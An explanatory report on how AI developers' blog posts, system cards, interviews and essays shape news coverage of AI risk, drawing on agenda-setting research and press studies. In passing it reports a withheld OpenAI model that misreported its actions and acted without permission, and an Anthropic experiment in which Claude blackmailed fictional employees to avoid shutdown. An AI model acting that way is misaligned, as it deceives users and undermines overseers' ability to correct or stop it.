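# How AI developers' public communications shape press coverage of AI risk

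## How companies and other outlets influence the news

AI developers, the companies that train leading AI models, publish test results, essays and warnings about the dangers of their own products alongside their product announcements. Journalists draw on this material from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind when they write about AI risk. These risks range from misbehaving products to extreme risk, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Communication researchers have studied for about half a century how organisations get their concerns into the news, and how outlets (newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and news sites) copy one another. Most of that research concerns elections, government and public health. Few studies directly measure the effect of AI developers, so this section uses concepts from research on those other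 subjects.

Coverage of an unreleased OpenAI model shows how companies and other outlets influence the news. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published a story by Maxwell Zeff, which Mint reprinted in India as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Zeff had interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about the company's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor at telling users accurately what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Reuters summarized the story the same day, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA ran the summary as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The summary relied on the Journal's reporting because OpenAI had not yet answered Reuters's request for comment.

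Other outlets followed within hours. A local US station, Boston 25 News, combined the Journal's story with one from the New York Times in *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), and quoted Jain through the Journal. The wording also began to change. The entertainment trade site TheWrap kept the company's mild phrase in its headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), while the technology site Android Authority described the same decision more harshly in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (Gangwar, 2026). Some of what outlets repeated had not come from OpenAI. Zeff had called the decision one of the clearest signs that misbehaving AI agents could slow the industry down, and an Indian newspaper, the Free Press Journal, repeated that judgement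 in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, with credit to the Journal.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting, the oldest concept in this field, is the effect of news coverage on which issues the public thinks are important, not on what it thinks about them. The political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. The first empirical test took place during the 1968 US presidential campaign.

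For that test, reported in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and kept 100 people who had not definitely decided how to vote. Interviewers asked them what they thought the key issues were, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers collected political coverage from the nine outlets that supplied nearly all of Chapel Hill's campaign news: four local newspapers, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They sorted the answers and the coverage into 15 categories and separated major items, such as front-page leads, from minor ones. The voters' emphasis on the main issues matched the outlets' emphasis almost exactly, with a correlation of +0.967 for major items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 would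 be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that such correlations do not prove an effect, since voters and journalists might have been responding to the same events. They thought this unlikely because few voters could observe a national campaign except through the news. They also tested whether people absorbed only the news about their own candidate. Among the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched all the news more closely than news about the preferred side in 18 of 24 comparisons. This favours agenda-setting over selective attention, but the study compared one town's voters as a group with a group of outlets and could not follow individual readers.

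An outlet's "agenda" here is its ranking of issues by salience (how much attention each one gets). Researchers usually measure salience as an issue's share of stories in a period. McCombs later stressed that the agenda results from countless daily decisions by many journalists and their supervisors, with no premeditated goal behind it. McCombs and Shaw also noted in the 1972 paper that the outlets' emphasis reflected the candidates' emphasis to a considerable degree. If so, part of the influence they measured began with the candidates.

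### From developer to outlet, and from outlet to outlet

Agenda building is the effect of outside sources on what the news covers. For AI risk, the sources of interest are developers. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviews studies of other sources. In one, Judy Turk tracked the material that press officers at six Louisiana state agencies gave to the state's major daily newspapers over eight weeks. Slightly more than half of it appeared in later stories. The press officers' priorities correlated at +0.84 with the stories that used their material, but at +0.57 with all the newspapers' stories about those agencies.

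Press coverage can also influence what public figures say. President Nixon's 1970 State of the Union address predicted the next month's coverage in most of the outlets studied. President Carter's 1978 address had no significant effect on coverage. Instead, the previous month's coverage appeared to have influenced his list of priorities. An AI developer might likewise publish on a danger because the press is already writing about it, so researchers use statistical tests to examine whether the publication or the coverage came first.

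Intermedia agenda-setting is the effect of one outlet's coverage on another's. In an experiment that Weaver and colleagues describe, Charles Whitney and Lee Becker demonstrated this effect by asking experienced newspaper and television editors to choose a smaller number of stories from a large news agency file. The editors tended to choose each kind of story in the same proportion as it appeared in the file (a correlation of +0.62). When the file held equal numbers of every kind, their choices showed no common pattern. At least in that setting, professional judgement about what is news depended heavily on what the agency supplied.

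Outlets follow one another partly because rewriting a competitor's story costs less than reporting a new one, and partly because journalists often trust prestigious outlets to recognise what matters. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (Stern, Livan and Smith, 2020) used the emotional tone of articles to map which outlets followed which on 200 topics in the news of 2016. It found that an outlet at the centre of the network for one topic could be a follower on another, so an outlet that leads on elections may not lead on AI.

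The two links are easy to confuse because a story that spreads by either route mentions the developer. Suppose ten outlets write about a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. If ten reporters read it and each decided it was news, the developer reached ten newsrooms directly. If one reporter read it and nine others rewrote that reporter's story, the developer reached only one directly, and the first outlet's choice of angle matters much more. In the Astra case, Jain's interview with Zeff is agenda building, and Reuters's summary is intermedia agenda-setting. Carry-over, the part of a source's attention or framing that reappears later in an outlet because of that source, can happen on either link. The causal part is hard to establish, since two outlets that report the same event will resemble each other even if neither influenced the other.

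### Three levels of influence

Influence on a news outlet can affect how much it covers a subject, how it describes the subject, or what it connects the subject with. *The Stability of Cable and Broadcast News Intermedia Agenda Setting* (Budak, Stroud and colleagues, 2023) uses these three levels to describe influence between outlets, and they apply equally well to influence from a developer.

The first level of influence is salience, or how much coverage a topic gets. If a developer's published warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks raises the share of an outlet's stories that cover this danger from 1% to 3%, the developer has influenced salience, even if all the stories are hostile to the company.

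The next level concerns attributes, the features that a text gives to its subject. Budak and colleagues distinguish broad themes, such as health care, from particular words, such as "mask". A frame is the way a text presents a problem, who is to blame for it and what should be done about it. Weaver and colleagues treat attributes and frames as overlapping but not identical, because a frame can also be an argument. For example, "deceptive" is an attribute of a model, but the claim that competition pushes companies into releasing unsafe models is harder to describe as an attribute. The Astra headlines frame the same facts very differently. "Didn't quite meet the bar" presents a company applying its own standard, while "lied, cheated" emphasizes a machine's misconduct.

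The last level is the network of linked ideas, meaning which subjects appear together. Reuters mentioned the Astra decision alongside a recent call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. Boston 25 News left out that call and connected the decision with OpenAI's delays in disclosing earlier incidents. People who regularly read stories like the Reuters one might come to associate model failures with an industry-wide pause, while regular readers of stories like Boston 25's might associate them with corporate secrecy.

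Budak and colleagues measured the second and third levels in US television coverage of COVID-19 in 2020. For attributes they turned each network's coverage into a list of counts, one for each theme or word, and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that outlets A and B use item i. The result is 1 when the outlets use the items in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. If one outlet wrote "deception" four times and "delay" once, and another did the reverse, the similarity would be 8/17, or about 0.47. To measure links between ideas, the researchers counted pairs of ideas within each stretch of speech. A speaker who mentions health care three times, finance twice and civil rights once produces 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 11 links, of which six, or 55%, join health care to finance. The researchers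 then calculated how central each idea was in the resulting network and compared the networks of different channels.

The channels were very similar. Similarity in themes exceeded 0.93 for every pair, and similarity in particular words ranged from about 0.80 to 0.97. But all the channels repeated statements by the same people and organizations, such as President Trump and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which alone would raise the scores. The same caution applies to AI coverage, because outlets that quote the same system card will share much of its vocabulary whether or not their reporters read each other's work.

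### Why ready-made material is valuable

An information subsidy is material that makes a story cheaper to produce, such as a press release, a report or an interview with an expert. The term comes from the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, whose *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982) described how corporations, officials, politicians and consumer advocates use the media and other channels to influence public policy. The source bears the cost of gathering and explaining the information, which saves the journalist time and gives the source some influence over what the journalist knows. Well-staffed newsrooms use these subsidies too. Leon Sigal, cited by Weaver and colleagues, found that nearly half of the front-page stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1949 and 1969 were based on press releases, press conferences and similar material.

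Developers can give reporters test results that are especially hard to get elsewhere. No outside reporter could have tested an unreleased model like Astra without OpenAI's help, and few newsrooms could have run such tests anyway. Jain supplied both the finding and the terms for describing it, including the company's term "scope authorization" for whether a model stays within the task it was given.

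A subsidy helps a newsroom more when it has fewer staff. Press Gazette (2026), a British trade publication, reports that Reach plans to cut 220 editorial jobs and create 60, and that the US newspaper group McClatchy has lost more than 90 roles. In a survey of 1,899 journalists in 19 markets, reported by RBR in *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026), 49% named a lack of resources as a challenge, up from 29%. The most visible decline is in US local reporting, where the number of journalists per 100,000 residents fell from 40 in 2002 to 7.8, according to an index described by O'Dwyer's in *Local News Collapse Triggers Loneliness* (2026). The survey and index figures come at least partly from Cision and Muck Rack, which sell public relations software and have an interest in the subject. Local newsrooms produce little original reporting on AI developers anyway, so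 staff losses are more likely to increase their dependence on national outlets, as in the Boston station's story.

Journalists do not necessarily use the material they receive. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the material sent to an Indianapolis station over four weeks in 1987. Less than a quarter passed the first selection, and producers kept items from government and business least often. *Subsidizing the news?*, a 2018 study of press releases and newspapers, notes that there is little long-run evidence for the common claim that journalists' reliance on such material has grown. Staff cuts give journalists a reason to rely on AI developers' material, but that alone does not show that they do.

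### Political closeness

Outlets also differ in their politics. Ideological proximity is how close two outlets are on a left-right scale. Researchers place outlets on the scale by the politics of their audience or by their content, and these methods sometimes give different results. Budak and colleagues put Fox News on the right, CNN and MSNBC on the left, and the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC nearer the centre. They also noted that some earlier studies had found real differences between CNN and MSNBC.

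Political closeness between outlets may affect how they frame a subject more than whether they cover it. In 1983 the West German alternative press promoted a boycott of the national census. According to a study by Mathes and Pfetsch that Weaver and colleagues summarise, the liberal weekly Die Zeit took up the issue, other liberal papers followed, and the conservative press eventually had to cover it as well. The liberal papers also adopted the alternative press's frame, but the conservative papers did not.

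An outlet's sympathy for a particular developer is distinct from its political leaning and may have commercial or personal roots. Pew Research Center (2026) noted, for example, that the news site Axios and OpenAI were expanding a partnership that would launch nine local newsletters. The partnership is not evidence of Axios's political leaning, nor does it show that Axios covers OpenAI favorably. Sympathy and political leaning can still be confused in the data. If two left-leaning outlets both distrust OpenAI, a critical story may spread quickly between them because of that distrust, but a researcher who looked only at their politics would attribute the spread to ideological similarity.

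Accounts of how the press covers AI risk differ on which of these influences matters most. One view is that developers' warnings and test reports largely determine how much coverage the subject gets and in what terms. Another is that journalists and events matter most, and developers get attention mainly when their material suits what newsrooms already want to report. A third is that an outlet's politics determines which dangers it covers and how it frames them, and that stories pass more easily between politically similar outlets.

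## What AI developers say about risk and where they say it

OpenAI explained its decision about Astra in an interview, but developers also discuss danger in blog posts, system cards, reports on misuse, long essays, social media posts and joint statements with their rivals. These channels differ in how much evidence they contain and how much work a journalist must do to get a story out of them.

### The channels

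AI developers publish many blog posts on their websites. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's site for *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), covering December 2015 to July 2025. Reporters can quote a post within minutes without calling anyone, because it is dated and official. Many posts are unrelated to danger, but some contain evidence about it. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades developers, lists five Anthropic posts relevant to extreme risk and notes that several include quantitative evidence.

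System cards go into far more detail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's cards often run to hundreds of pages. A reporter on deadline is unlikely to read that much, so the developer's choice of highlights is important. Amodei writes that Anthropic publicises especially worrying behaviour "more loudly", and gives blackmail as his example. In that experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its off switch. Models from other developers often did the same. The result is easy to summarise in a sentence, but a summary that short may well omit that the employees were fictional.

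Threat reports describe how people have already misused a developer's products. OpenAI has published them since February 2024. Its reports name the groups behind covert influence campaigns, list how many accounts it has banned and explain the methods used, such as phishing. Google published a similar report on its Gemini models in January 2025, and Anthropic published one on Claude that March. Unlike forecasts, these reports give journalists an event and a culprit to write about. They also present the developer as having caught the culprit, and outsiders can rarely check the account data behind them.

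Executives' essays, often published on personal websites, give journalists a signed argument and lines to quote. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on his blog to an arson attack on his home, writing that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" (Axios, 2026).

In interviews and public testimony, developers answer other people's questions. An interview can give an outlet an exclusive, but the journalist helps shape the message. If an interviewer raises extinction and an executive answers, the quotation reflects the interviewer's interests as well as the developer's. A researcher who counts that quotation as a developer's warning and then looks for its effect on press coverage is partly measuring the press's effect on itself.

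Social media posts take the least effort and usually have the least substance. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote on X that "AI and robots will replace all jobs", which could serve as a headline but came with no evidence. Product announcements can also become news about risk, even when they contain no warning. Axios, in *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*, reported in February 2026 that IBM's shares fell 13% after an Anthropic announcement about legacy code, the ageing software that many companies still use. However, the text that caused the most alarm in the markets at that time, a 7,000-word memo about a hypothetical AI future, was not written by a developer.

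Joint statements contain few details and are newsworthy because of who signs them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

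Companies differ greatly in how much of this material they supply. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 technology companies on eight promises made to the US government, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. A low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without publishing proof, but either way journalists had less published evidence to quote.

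### The vocabulary of OpenAI's website

Wilfley and colleagues measured how OpenAI's language changed over almost ten years. They examined 424 web articles and 180 research publications; 31 of the publications used some form of the word "ethics". They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and counted how often each concept appeared each year. They then used software to cluster common two-word and three-word phrases by meaning. They also read the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety label, to see how OpenAI used the words.

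The table gives some of their counts for the web articles.

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The words "safety" and "risk" dominate from 2023 onwards, while "ethics" hardly appears. Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety" mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the research publications, at 17.2%, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from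 outside the company. OpenAI's academic readers therefore saw a somewhat different vocabulary from the general public.

These are raw counts, so they rise whenever a company publishes more or longer articles. Comparing two words within the same year avoids that problem. "Risk" appeared 16 times for every 100 uses of "safe" or "safety" in 2019, 70 times in 2022 and 56 times in 2024. Both were used much more after 2022, but "risk" did not increase relative to "safety". The 2019 figure is unusual because OpenAI had just released a research tool called Safety Gym.

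The count for "policy" is misleading. Its peak of 143 in 2017 had almost nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error, a policy is the rule by which the program chooses its next action. OpenAI mostly used the word for rules and regulation only in later years. The yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles, although the researchers' own reading implies at least 21 uses. The row may count articles, or only one form of the word, so the contrast between 7 and 687 is probably somewhat exaggerated, though it would still be very large after any correction.

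Even a perfect word count would not show how a statement frames risk. "This model is safe" reassures and "we cannot yet make this safe" warns, but both add one to the same total. The count for "risk" does not show whether OpenAI meant extinction, fraud or a delayed product. Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without changing conduct. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the shift in vocabulary. They did not examine OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI almost never mentions ethics, which makes it an odd example of the practice.

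### Which developers discuss extreme risk

The broadest comparison between developers comes from the Future of Life Institute. One indicator in its index is whether a company and its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophe, and how often, specifically and prominently they discuss it. The institute considers blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not system cards or technical papers. It covered seven developers in July 2025 and nine a year later in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3.

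The indicator is a collection of examples and has no score of its own. In the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute warned that its search had no formal structure and that prominent media reports had probably skewed the results. An executive journalists often quote will therefore look more outspoken than one they ignore. The institute is also a party to the debate. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

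Anthropic talks about extreme risk the most consistently. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI might enable people to create biological weapons within two or three years, and he has repeatedly warned of threats to millions of lives. According to the Future of Life Institute, his warnings had become sharper by 2026 even as the company weakened its promises. In February of that year, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards, and turned some binding commitments into industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone.

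Leaders of several other developers say things about risk that their companies do not. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, regularly discusses loss of control and deception by AI systems in interviews. Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent company, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out", and in 2026 spoke of the digital divide and changes in the workforce. Musk told jurors in his 2026 lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all", but xAI publishes nothing on the subject. Z.ai's corporate communications don't address it either, although its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. A study that collected only corporate press releases would miss most of these warnings.

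Altman's tone has changed the most. In 2015 he predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 he asked US senators to require licences for powerful models. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI still discusses risk, and in a 2026 policy paper it proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on automation, and government plans for containing AI systems that copy themselves and cannot easily be recalled.

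Meta has moved in the other direction. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company focused more on risks that were already visible. Since LeCun left in November 2025, the institute has found more emphasis on catastrophe in Meta's communications. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, still calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and thinks the biggest near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote.

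In 2025 the institute found no discussion of extreme risk by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its leaders. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told the company not to deal with the media without approval. The 2026 edition describes DeepSeek's staff as slightly more engaged with existential risk, but its main example is a warning about jobs. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference that AI would free people from work entirely and so "shake society to its core". DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Reporters who want to cover the dangers of DeepSeek's models must rely largely on outside researchers, governments and competitors.

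By mid-2026 the three most prominent developers had moved closer together on pausing development. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would support a pause. All of them attached heavy conditions. Well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

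### Warning, product news and policy in one essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal website on January 26, 2026. It is about 20,000 words long, which makes it one of the longest statements on risk by the head of an AI developer. It also shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from other corporate messages.

Amodei begins his warning by asking readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, with 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He then describes five dangers. The AI systems might pursue hostile goals of their own. Terrorists or disturbed individuals might use them to kill on a huge scale, and a government or company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful systems could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and the speed of change might have unforeseen effects.

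Within a few pages on biological weapons, Amodei discusses the danger, his company's product and the laws he wants. Making such a weapon has until now required rare expertise, and the people who have it seldom want to commit mass murder. Amodei fears that AI will give the ability to people who do. He reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested language models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including a classifier, which is a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. For some models, classifiers account for close to 5% of the running cost. Amodei notes that nothing requires competitors to bear the same expense. He asks for laws that would make developers disclose their risks and safeguards, perhaps followed soon by stricter rules on biological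 weapons.

The measurement is evidence of both danger and Claude's power. The classifier is both a safeguard and a selling point, and its cost supports an argument for regulating rivals. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's training methods at length and recalls that his sister found Claude better at diagnosis than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. He also mentions that the company's value rose more than sixfold in a year when it publicly disagreed with government policy.

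Amodei asks governments for much more than disclosure. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and he supports compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, limits on surveillance with AI, and higher taxes on the very rich. His argument forms a complete frame, in which the problem is a technology that developers cannot reliably control. He blames commercial competition, careless rivals and authoritarian governments, above all China's, but concedes that AI companies, by implication including his own, are also a danger. His remedy is limited domestic regulation and export controls. He dismissed stopping development as "fundamentally untenable" only months before Anthropic endorsed the option of a pause.

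Amodei qualifies his warnings. He criticises "doomerism", says that the odds of overcoming the risks are good, and writes that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Citations of the essay can omit these qualifications. The Future of Life Institute, for example, cites it for a roughly 25% probability of catastrophe and does not mention the disclaimer.

A journalist summarizing all this in one headline could choose the bioweapons, the attack on chip sales, the taxes or the product. The next day, in the business magazine Fortune, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, under the headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*.

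## The view that developers lead the coverage

Amodei supplied the subject of the coverage of his essay, whichever part a journalist put in the headline. On one view, developers generally lead AI coverage in this way. A reporter may distrust a company and still write about the topic it chose, on the day it chose, and quote mainly its executives.

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a former director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, holds a moderate version of this view. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he writes that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often accept their claims about what the technology can do now or might do later. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They argue that large technology companies own outlets, fund journalism and control the platforms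 that carry news to its audience, so journalists must help spread the industry's account or "face exclusion". They also cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who lists four ways to capture the media: ownership, financial incentives, censorship and "cognitive capture". In cognitive capture, journalists come to see the subject as the industry does, without needing to be pressured.

The argument begins with developers' control of information about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies now make more than 90% of notable AI models, and the most capable systems are the least transparent. Developers increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the datasets and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Reporters often have to rely on the developer for test results too, as they did with Astra.

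Developers also choose when to release a model or a report. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (2026), the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that companies' constant launches generate coverage, and that newsrooms have often moved on before anyone can tell whether a product worked. In 2025, the measurement company CARMA reported in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that optimistic coverage peaked around model launches, major conferences and large investment announcements, then faded.

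Finally, developers supply people worth quoting. Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow News that some of the most prominent people in AI had said their products would put most people out of work. Warzel said reporters have to ask about a statement like that. This part of the argument bears most directly on AI risk, because the developer's own warning makes the danger newsworthy.

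The view is more about which subjects the press covers than about the tone of the coverage, so hostile articles do not refute it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that three leading newspapers were more critical of AI than scholars had assumed, which is consistent with the view. The view would be hard to defend if outlets mostly wrote about dangers that developers had not raised, or if coverage rose and fell regardless of what developers published.

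### Whom journalists quote

The best-known figures come from *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard that examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Industry products, initiatives or announcements were the occasion for nearly 60% of the articles. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources and universities 17%.

The figure for pegs is better evidence than the figure for sources, because a peg is the reason a story exists, while a source may be someone the reporter called afterwards. Two thirds of the sources came from outside industry, and the "industry" category was broad and did not separate out the few companies that train leading models. The outlets also did not all focus on the same subjects, with right-leaning ones emphasising economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones emphasising ethics and discrimination.

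Journalists who seek an independent opinion from academics may still end up with someone who has industry ties. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* used Google Scholar to identify the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in the United Kingdom and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each of them in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019. Forty-nine of the 300 scholars, or 16%, had an industry affiliation. They received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations.

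The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each scholar's citations, field, career length and gender. They estimated that scholars with industry ties received on average 34.6 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, but warned that these estimates were very uncertain. The raw totals imply smaller but still large gaps, of about 8 to 1 in Britain and 11 to 1 in the United States.

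A few famous people account for much of the pattern. Twelve scholars received 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 never appeared in the news sample. British technology journalists gave the researchers some reasons. One received at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others denied doing this. Another said that when broadcasters find someone who speaks well, they keep going back to that person. A tabloid reporter admitted rewriting other journalists' material, including quotations, so an interview arranged by one company's press office could put the same scholar in several outlets.

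None of this shows that a company's publicity made the scholars famous. Technology companies had been hiring prominent academics, and the Reuters Institute's researchers accept that the scholars' fame may have led to their industry ties. The researchers also did not measure whether scholars with such ties spoke about AI's dangers differently from their colleagues.

Researchers in Canada give government a larger role in shaping coverage. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, note that Ottawa launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and that public funding has since passed $1 billion. According to Nielsen's summary of their findings, Canadian outlets treated AI more as business news than as science and gave little room to critics.

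Nielsen also cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors. Most of the research they reviewed found that coverage of AI had increased strongly, was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms. Companies that led the press would presumably steer it towards favourable coverage of their products, but excited investors and ambitious ministers could have the same effect. The review is also weak evidence about coverage of AI risk, since articles that present a technology as good for business are mostly not about its dangers.

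Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, classified the people in New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 by where they worked. Commercial technology companies employed 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned. Civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, accounted for 3.5% of those mentioned and, according to the full report, Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* (2024), 6% of those quoted.

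Barakat also found that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". One article gave critics a single sentence, in which unnamed academics and civil society groups warned that AI could kill jobs, spread disinformation and disrupt elections.

Barakat's 67% and the 33% found in Britain do not show that industry's share doubled in six years, because the British researchers studied six outlets in another country and may have defined "industry" differently. Birhane and colleagues describe Barakat's figure imprecisely when they write that the newspaper quoted technology companies 67% of the time. The figure is a percentage of people, and one person can supply many quotations.

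Birhane and colleagues also cite Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden's 2023 analysis of 1,000 articles. It found that companies were quoted by far the most, and that no civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted people or organisations. A ranking like this favours groups with a few prominent members. Hundreds of campaigners, each quoted once or twice, could together account for a substantial share of the quotations without any of them making the list.

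### The French press from 2012 to 2022

An analysis of the French press asked more directly whether companies and governments had put AI on the agenda from above. The researchers collected 13,795 articles that nine national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, together with about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. They tested three hypotheses:

- AI entered the media agenda through announcements by large technology companies and governments, not through events in civil society.
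- The framing of AI relied mainly on government and industry, to the exclusion of people with other visions of the technology.
- Part of the framing nevertheless challenged those dominant voices.

The researchers used software to divide articles into short passages and group those in which the same words tend to occur together. They treated each group as a frame and checked when it became unusually common. They also mapped which people and organisations were frequently named together in the newspaper articles.

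The number of newspaper articles rose sharply in 2018, the year President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. Between 2016 and 2019, passages about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the newspaper text, and those about the international economy and the American and Chinese technology giants made up 18%. The four main groups of names were technology companies and their leaders, French and European politicians, carmakers, and the defence and aerospace industries. A much smaller group included a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee.

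The researchers considered the first two hypotheses confirmed and found support for the third. Criticism of facial recognition became prominent after the city of Nice tested the technology at its 2019 carnival, and from 2020 the vocabulary of left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers diverged.

Their evidence for the first hypothesis is weaker than this verdict suggests. Coverage and official activity grew in the same years, but the researchers did not test whether articles followed particular announcements. The mapping of names shows whom journalists wrote about, not who prompted the articles. Half of the articles came from two business dailies, Les Échos and La Tribune, which would be expected to write about companies. The government also seems to have played at least as large a part as the technology companies. The study period ended five months before the release of ChatGPT.

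In France, industry and government may have led the coverage of AI as an economic subject while others introduced the subject of danger. Passages about danger first became prominent in 2015, when newspapers extensively covered an open letter about autonomous weapons. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI later that year. Musk's signature complicates this reading, but the letter was a warning from scientists and celebrities rather than a company's announcement.

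### Corporate capture

Birhane and colleagues study corporate capture, in which public bodies and rules come to serve companies instead of the public. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and grouped them into five categories. The mechanisms include lobbying, bribery, ignoring existing laws, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 reported instances of these mechanisms. The most common types were attempts to influence public discussion and knowledge, and ways of evading the law.

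The paper also found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an "AI race", were also common.

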